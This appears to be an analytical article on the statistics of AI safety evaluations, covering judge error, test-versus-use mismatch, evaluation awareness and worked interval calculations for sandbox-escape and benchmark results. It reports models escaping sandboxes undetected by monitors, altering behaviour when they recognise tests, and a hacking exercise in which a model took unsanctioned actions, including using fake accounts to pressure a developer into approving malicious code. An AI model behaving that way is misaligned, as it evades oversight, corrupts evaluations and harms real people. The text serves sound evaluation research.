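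The correction is easy if evaluators know what share of failures the judge catches. Fourteen known failures, all caught, are enough to show that the share is at least 80%, because a judge that catches exactly 80% of failures would catch all fourteen only 4.4% of the time. But it is difficult to find fourteen realistic examples of a catastrophic failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and still describes its counts as lower bounds. Such examples may also be easier for a monitor to catch, so the measured share may be too high for subtler cheating.

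False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 trials and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. In a million trials, the judge flags about 1,000 harmless answers and at most about 10 harmful ones. Even a model that never fails would have a 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 2,995 trials.

If people reread the flagged answers and clear 99% of the false alarms, about ten false alarms remain in the million trials, as many as there are real failures. Reviewers also clear some real failures by mistake. If the judge catches 80% of real failures and reviewers wrongly clear 10% of those, the whole process catches 72%, and a zero-failure test needs about 4.2/L trials.

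Disagreements between judges are far more common than catastrophic failures. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge the same answers. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 32% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B received more than one label. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, 27% did.

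A judge distorts a comparison, as a monitor of live use does, if it catches a larger share of one model's failures than of the other's. Once reviewers have removed the false alarms,

observed pB / pA = true pB / pA × (share of B's failures caught / share of A's failures caught)

If the judge catches 90% of A's failures and 30% of B's, B will appear to fail a third less often than A even if it actually fails twice as often. Unequal detection also makes the conditional test misleading. If A and B are equally safe but the judge catches twice as large a share of A's failures, each detected failure has a 2/3 probability of being A's. The chance that five detected failures are all A's is then 13%, not 3.1%, and a significant result would require eight failures for A and none for B.

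Newer models may well be harder to catch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

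Evaluators should measure how often the judge catches known failures from A and, separately, from B. If they have too few examples, they can calculate how much the two rates would have to differ to overturn their result, and consider whether a difference that large is plausible.

### When real use brings different cases

Even with independent trials and a perfect judge, the upper bound applies only to the distribution of cases in the test. Kaur gives the extreme example of a model that fails only on one kind of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The model would pass the test and then fail nearly all the time in use. A test with no failures therefore puts no limit on failures in real use unless evaluators add an assumption that links the test to the operational profile, the distribution of cases in real use.

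Kaur also compared prompts from two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to each other was 0.18 in wording and 0.19 in meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.06 on both measures.

This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary users, but their designers never meant them to. For catastrophic harm, the important comparison is with real attackers' requests, which the benchmarks could closely resemble even if they are far from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

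Bishop and Povyakalo offer a way to calculate the effect of a changed profile. They divide the cases into classes. If class i had nᵢ clean tests and makes up a share uᵢ of real use, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is about

the largest value of (uᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The logarithm is about 3 at 95% confidence. When the test has the same mix of cases as real use, every uᵢ / nᵢ equals 1 divided by the total number of tests, and the formula becomes the rule of three. Otherwise, the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use determines the bound, because in the worst case all the failures are in that class. The next table gives the paper's example.

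| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share of use after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

Before the change, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.1%. Afterwards the bound is 4.0%, about 40 times as high. Six clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% in class 3, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. (The simple formula gives 5.1%, since it always errs on the cautious side.)

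The remedy is to test rare classes more than their expected share. With 300 extra tests of class 3, a 10-percentage-point rise in any one class's share multiplies the bound by at most 2.3. With 300 extra tests of every class, which makes the whole test 50% longer, the bound stays at 0.1%.

If evaluators know only that no category will exceed a certain share of use, they can plan for that share in every category. Suppose they divide a language model's use into 20 categories, none of which will make up more than 20% of requests. To support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, they then need 600 trials without a failure in each category, or 12,000 in total, four times the number for a known mix. The model could fail every request in an untested category, so that category adds its whole share of use to the bound. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 0.5% of real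 use, it cannot by itself support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

A different mix of cases can also reverse a comparison. In this invented example, the two models have different weaknesses.

| | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Agent tasks | 1% | 0.5% |
| Test with half of each | 0.55% | 0.40% |
| Use with 90% conversations | 0.19% | 0.32% |

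B is safer in the test but A is safer in use, although neither model has changed. Evaluators can avoid this reversal by reporting both models' results for each category, so that readers can weight the categories to match their own mix of cases.

### Tests that are harder than real use

Many evaluators choose difficult cases and argue that a model that passes them will do at least as well in ordinary use. If the failure rate in the test is at least as high as in use, a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate in use. Salako and Zhao's analysis gives this argument some support. Mixing difficult cases with easy ones tends to make failures alternate with successes, and in their analysis that kind of dependence did not reduce confidence.

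If evaluators also know that the difficult cases make failures at least ten times as common, 300 trials without a failure can provide as much evidence as 3,000 on ordinary cases. Engineers get such factors from experience with heat, voltage and vibration, which make electronics fail sooner. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) applies the idea to language models by treating a higher temperature setting as a form of stress, with mixed results. The failure rate of a small Gemma model rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the larger comparison of four models, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The models Larsen tested complied with harmful requests least often at the highest temperature, possibly because their answers were less coherent. A tester who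 raised the temperature to be cautious could therefore make some models look safer.

Test cases that look dangerous can also be easy for models to handle. Larsen found that prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" got slightly more consistent answers than others, perhaps because such words are easy for the models to detect. The blatant requests that fill a benchmark may be less demanding than the disguised requests of a skilled attacker.

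Even when the argument works, it gives only an upper bound on pB in use, which can show that pB is below a fixed limit. To show that B is safer than A, evaluators also need a lower bound on pA in use. A's failures on unusually hard cases do not provide one, because A may fail on those cases more often than B and still be just as safe with ordinary requests.

### Models that recognise the test

Language models may behave differently when they are being tested, unlike reactor software, which responds to its inputs in the same way whether or not engineers are testing it. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues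 (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) describes research finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring how often the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested than how often it considers that possibility. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to the system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus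 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

A model that recognises a test can behave worse than it would in real use if it treats its actions as having no real consequences, though people usually worry that it will behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which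 the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A stated belief that a situation is a test may therefore be an excuse for the behaviour rather than its cause.

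More trials do not solve the problem, because they only measure behaviour in the test more precisely. Let h be the share of would-be failures that a model avoids because it recognises the test. Then

failure rate in the test = (1 − h) × failure rate in use

If h were 96%, a zero-failure test would need 75/L trials instead of 3/L, and if h were 100%, no number of trials would be enough. Nobody can determine h from the test results, and AISI's 96% doesn't estimate it, because the model may consider that it is in a test and still behave normally. The cases with the highest stakes may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, which would leave mostly the least important cases among the unrecognised trials. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers a test, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits what we can learn from them together. This is close to Salako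 and Zhao's worst case, in which the outcome never changes.

If h differs between the models, the comparison is biased, because the observed ratio pB / pA is the true ratio multiplied by (1 − hB) / (1 − hA).

| hA | hB | What the test shows if A and B are equally safe in use |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 43% | B fails 16% less often |
| 80% | 90% | B fails half as often |
| 80% | 96% | B fails a fifth as often |

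The first row uses Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 and assumes, for illustration, that awareness of being evaluated prevented a failure whenever it shaped a choice. When this awareness is common, a modest difference between the models has a large effect on the result. After the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

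One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic tool responses and data, since inconsistencies can reveal that a task is a test. The best measured example is OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, which a judge could hardly distinguish from real ones, although the model under test might notice clues that the judge missed.

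Replaying real conversations gives a more direct check. OpenAI's forecasts from such replays had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so models' recognition of the test cannot have distorted most of those rates very much. But the forecasts covered mild and fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. For catastrophic failures, there is no rate from real use to compare a forecast with.

Evaluators can also test for this effect by running the same cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If either model's failure rate changes, recognising the test affects that model's behaviour, and the direction of the change shows whether the test makes the model look safer than it is. This again requires failures that are common enough to count. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning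 mentions a simulation. This rule works at any failure rate. Evaluators who discarded such runs would have to trust the model's own account of why it did harm, and a model that cited a simulation more often would get a better score.

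## Checking a published claim that one model is safer

Someone who reads that one model is safer than another usually has only a few published figures to go on. These are often enough to work out what the test could have shown:

1. Find the number of failures and the number of trials for each model, and what the evaluators counted as a failure and as a trial.
2. Calculate a 95% interval for each failure rate and for the ratio between them.
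3. Work out the smallest difference that a test of this size would probably have detected.
4. Write the strongest sentence that holds across the whole interval for the ratio.

Suppose A fails kA times in nA trials and B fails kB times in nB trials. An approximate 95% interval for pB / pA runs from the observed ratio divided by F to the observed ratio multiplied by F, where

F = exp(1.96 × √(1/kA + 1/kB − 1/nA − 1/nB))

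When failures are rare, the last two terms hardly matter, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. F is about 2.4 if each model fails 10 times and about 1.3 if each fails 100 times.

The approximation is poor when either model has fewer than about ten failures, and it does not work when one has none. In either case, readers can use the reasoning behind the conditional test and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, s, on B's share of all the failures. If both models had the same number of trials, pB / pA is at most s / (1 − s). With five failures by A and none by B, s is 45%, so B's failure rate is at most 0.82 times A's, at one-sided 95% confidence.

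Both methods assume independent trials and an accurate judge, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

### Finding the counts

Kaur looked for exact counts in nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result gave both the number of failures and the number of trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between trials.

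The Claude 2 model card gives a count of four failures in 328 prompts but not the failure rate per response. A reader can still put limits on that rate. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur adds that the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the flagged prompts.

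Testing the next model on these 328 prompts also could not have shown an improvement. Even if it had passed them all, the result would have been four failures against none, and the conditional test requires at least five against none.

A more recent example is the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic reports the number of failures and the number of trials, and counts each complete run as one trial. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 10% to 36%. Because the rate is so high, 16 runs of a newer model with no unsanctioned actions would be enough to show that it takes them less often, at the one-sided 5% level. But the newer model would need to be tested under the same conditions, and AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access, which is no longer standard in its hacking tests. Without internet access, a newer model would have less opportunity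 to affect real people, so its results would not be comparable.

Small differences in set-up can also change the results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable configurations. They varied the template around the user's message, the rules for which characters the attack could use, and the precision of the model's weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Two models could therefore be equally safe even if separate publications report success rates of 71% for one and 85% for the other.

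### Three figures from one sandbox test

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported how often it broke out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a result that made the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Each trial is one scenario, and the model fails if it uses material from outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives failure rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, from more than 1,800 scenarios.

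The next table assumes exactly 1,800 scenarios per model. Its last column gives the number of scenarios per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from Mythos 5.2 with a two-sided 5% test, if the reported rates were the true rates.

| Model | Failures, approximately | Failure rate (95% interval) | Mythos 5.2's rate divided by this model's (95% interval) | Scenarios needed per model |
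|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 56 | 3.1% (2.4% to 4.0%) | – | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 59 | 3.3% (2.5% to 4.2%) | 0.95 (0.66 to 1.36) | 120,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 92 | 5.1% (4.1% to 6.2%) | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.84) | 1,500 |
| Mythos 5 | 702 | 39% (36.7% to 41.3%) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 20 |

The test cannot rank Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Their results differ by only three to five scenarios, depending on how Anthropic rounded the percentages. If the true rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, a test of this size would find a significant difference about 6% of the time, barely more often than if the rates were equal. The test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Mythos 5.2's true rate was about 1.8% or lower, a little over half of Opus 5.5's.

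Pairing the results by scenario would not make the difference statistically significant. In the most favourable case, Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed and up to five more. McNemar's test would require at least six scenarios that only Opus 5.5 failed to reach two-sided significance at the 5% level.

Even a significant difference of this size might come from the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness prevented failures in the sandbox as often as it shaped choices in the audits that cheema discusses (43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5), Mythos 5.2 would appear to fail 11% less often than Opus 5.5 even if the two models were equally safe. That is larger than the observed gap of about 5%.

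The comparison with Mythos 5 is much stronger. The test had about 90 times as many scenarios as it needed to detect the difference, so the conclusion would hold even if the scenarios were highly correlated. The improvement over Sonnet 5.5 is significant if the scenarios are independent, but it would no longer be significant in an unpaired test if correlation reduced the effective sample size to below about 760.

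The claim of "fewer sandbox escapes" is therefore clearly true relative to Mythos 5, but the data do not show it relative to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) compares the new model's speed with that of Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5 is not the immediate predecessor. A developer can make an improvement look larger by skipping a release in the comparison, so readers should look for the figure for the latest model that the new one replaces.

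### What counts as an escape

A separate Anthropic test, Siren, includes that figure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving agents routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Siren separately counts how often a model tries to reach outside, how often it uses what it finds, and how often it does so without any reasonable authorisation (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). Anthropic calls unauthorised use "misaligned use".

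The choice between these counts greatly changes the result. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but had misaligned-use rates of only 0.6% to 1.6%. Someone could therefore write that the newest models escape in up to a third of scenarios or in fewer than 2%, depending on the definition.

The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2's rate was at most about an eighth of Mythos 5.1's. The scenarios use only 26 sandboxes, so their results are probably correlated. If the correlation within each sandbox were 0.1, 1,700 scenarios would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones. That would still be more than enough, because detecting a fall from 12.7% to 1.6% takes only about 80 independent scenarios.

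Siren also includes results at or near zero. Anthropic tested a combination of clear rules about the sandbox, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and an automatic check of actions before they run. With all three protections in place, 杨 reports misaligned use of 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

If each model again ran about 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5's 0.1% failure rate means one or two failures, and Mythos 5.2's 0% means none, with a 95% upper bound of 0.18%, or about 1 in 570. That is too few failures to show which model is safer. At 95% confidence, Mythos 5.2's true failure rate could still be up to 3.5 times Mythos 5's if Mythos 5 failed twice, and up to 19 times if it failed once. If Mythos 5's true rate with the protections is 0.1% and Mythos 5.2 never fails, evaluators would need about 6,700 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of showing that Mythos 5.2 is safer, even with a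 one-sided test.

The protections lowered the failure rate, which made the models harder to compare. The large difference without protections may not remain when they are in place, because they may work better on one model than on the other.

### A comparison that depended on the judge

An older example shows how a significant result can depend on who scores the answers. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company's o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than competing models. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the paper's results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public test suites supported this claim. One suite, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a model fails when it refuses one. The other, StrongREJECT, contains 313 harmful prompts, and a model fails when it gives a harmful answer.

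Beyer and colleagues estimated some of the counts by measuring the bars and points in a published figure, down to the pixel. For the last row of the table, they used percentages from human judges, which Guan and colleagues had reported in an appendix.

| Test | Failures by o1 | Failures by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ratio (95% interval) | Two-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 18 | 28 | 0.64 (0.37 to 1.13) | 12% |
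| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 39 | 66 | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.85) | 0.4% |
| StrongREJECT, human judges | 25 | 31 | 0.81 (0.49 to 1.33) | 38% |

o1 looked significantly safer than Claude on harmful requests when an automated judge scored the responses, but the difference was no longer significant when humans scored them. The automated judge counted about 14 more failures than the human judges for o1 and about 35 more for Claude. A larger test scored by the same automated judge would have made the estimated difference more precise without removing this bias.

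The human scores do not show that the two models were equally safe either. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 8% and 10% takes about 3,200 prompts per model, ten times as many as StrongREJECT contains. Beyer and colleagues also stress that Guan and colleagues' paper included results from larger internal test sets, so its overall findings remain well supported.

A prompt-by-prompt comparison might have shown a significant difference on XSTest. In the best case for o1, it handled every prompt that Claude handled and ten more, and McNemar's test would give a P-value of 0.2%. Readers can't check this from a chart of total scores, which doesn't show how many failures the two models shared.

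### Clean records on public test suites

Many safety claims rely on a model passing a public test suite without a failure. Kaur's audit of eight suites provides a calculation for judging such a result. The next table applies it to five of the suites, for a model that fails once in 1,000 trials.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance that the model passes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record |
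|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench, subset | 2,100 | 12% | 0.14% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 trials is therefore more likely than not to have no failures on four of the five suites. Kaur argues that a developer should report the upper bound instead of only stating that the model gave no harmful answers.

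Readers also need to check what the suite measures. Kaur notes that XSTest tests for excessive refusals and that SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Passing every XSTest case would show that a model rarely refuses harmless requests, which is no evidence that it refuses dangerous ones. A model could choose the right answers on SafetyBench and still help with a harmful request.

Public suites are more useful for common failures than for rare ones. When the older model fails 8% of the time, four of the eight suites have at least 80% power to detect a halving of the failure rate, but none do when it fails 1% of the time.

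Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that evaluators can easily show that a model can do something, but rarely show that it cannot do so at a rate that matters for policy. To check whether a published result had enough trials, readers can compare 3/n with the highest success rate consistent with the policy claim. If a model never succeeded in 50 attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate could still be as high as 6%. That result may be informative, but it does not justify calling the model incapable of the task.

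### What to report and how to word it

Kaur proposes a 22-entry reporting template that developers would complete for each model and kind of harm when a test finds no failures. If a failure is probably too rare for any feasible test to rule out, developers would have to say so and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur also recommends that, before testing, developers publish the kinds of harm, the failure rates they want to detect and their decision rules.

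A comparison needs some additional information, because Kaur's template covers one model at a time. This shorter version covers both.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The harm, the test conditions and the model used for comparison | To check that the claim and the test concern the same thing |
| The trial unit and the definition of a failure | To avoid mixing responses with prompts, or attempts with completed escapes |
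| Exact failures and trials for each model | To calculate the intervals |
| Cases on which only A failed, and cases on which only B failed | To compare the models case by case |
| The number of templates or environments, and the correlation within them | To estimate how many independent trials there were |
| How often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms, for each model | To check whether the judge favours one model |
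| The ratio of the failure rates, with its interval | To see how much better or worse B could be |
| The smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and its power | To interpret a result that is not significant |

The wording of a claim should match the interval for the ratio. If the whole interval lies below 1, a developer can write that B failed less often in the test. If the interval includes 1 but is narrow, the developer can state how much worse B could be. If it extends far above and below 1, the developer can report the counts but not rank the models. The next table applies this to Anthropic's results, assuming the same numbers of scenarios as before.

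| Claim | Verdict | A sentence that the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 uses outside material less often than Mythos 5. | Supported | In about 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1% and Mythos 5 in 39%, a reduction of 90% to 94%. |
| Mythos 5.2 is at least as safe as Opus 5.5 in this test. | Partly supported | Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 used outside material in 3.1% and 3.3% of scenarios. The rate for Mythos 5.2 could be anywhere from 34% lower to 36% higher, so the test does not show which is safer. |
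| With all three protections in place, Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5. | Unsupported | With all three protections in place, Mythos 5.2 had no misaligned use in about 1,700 scenarios and Mythos 5 had one or two cases, which is too few to rank them. |
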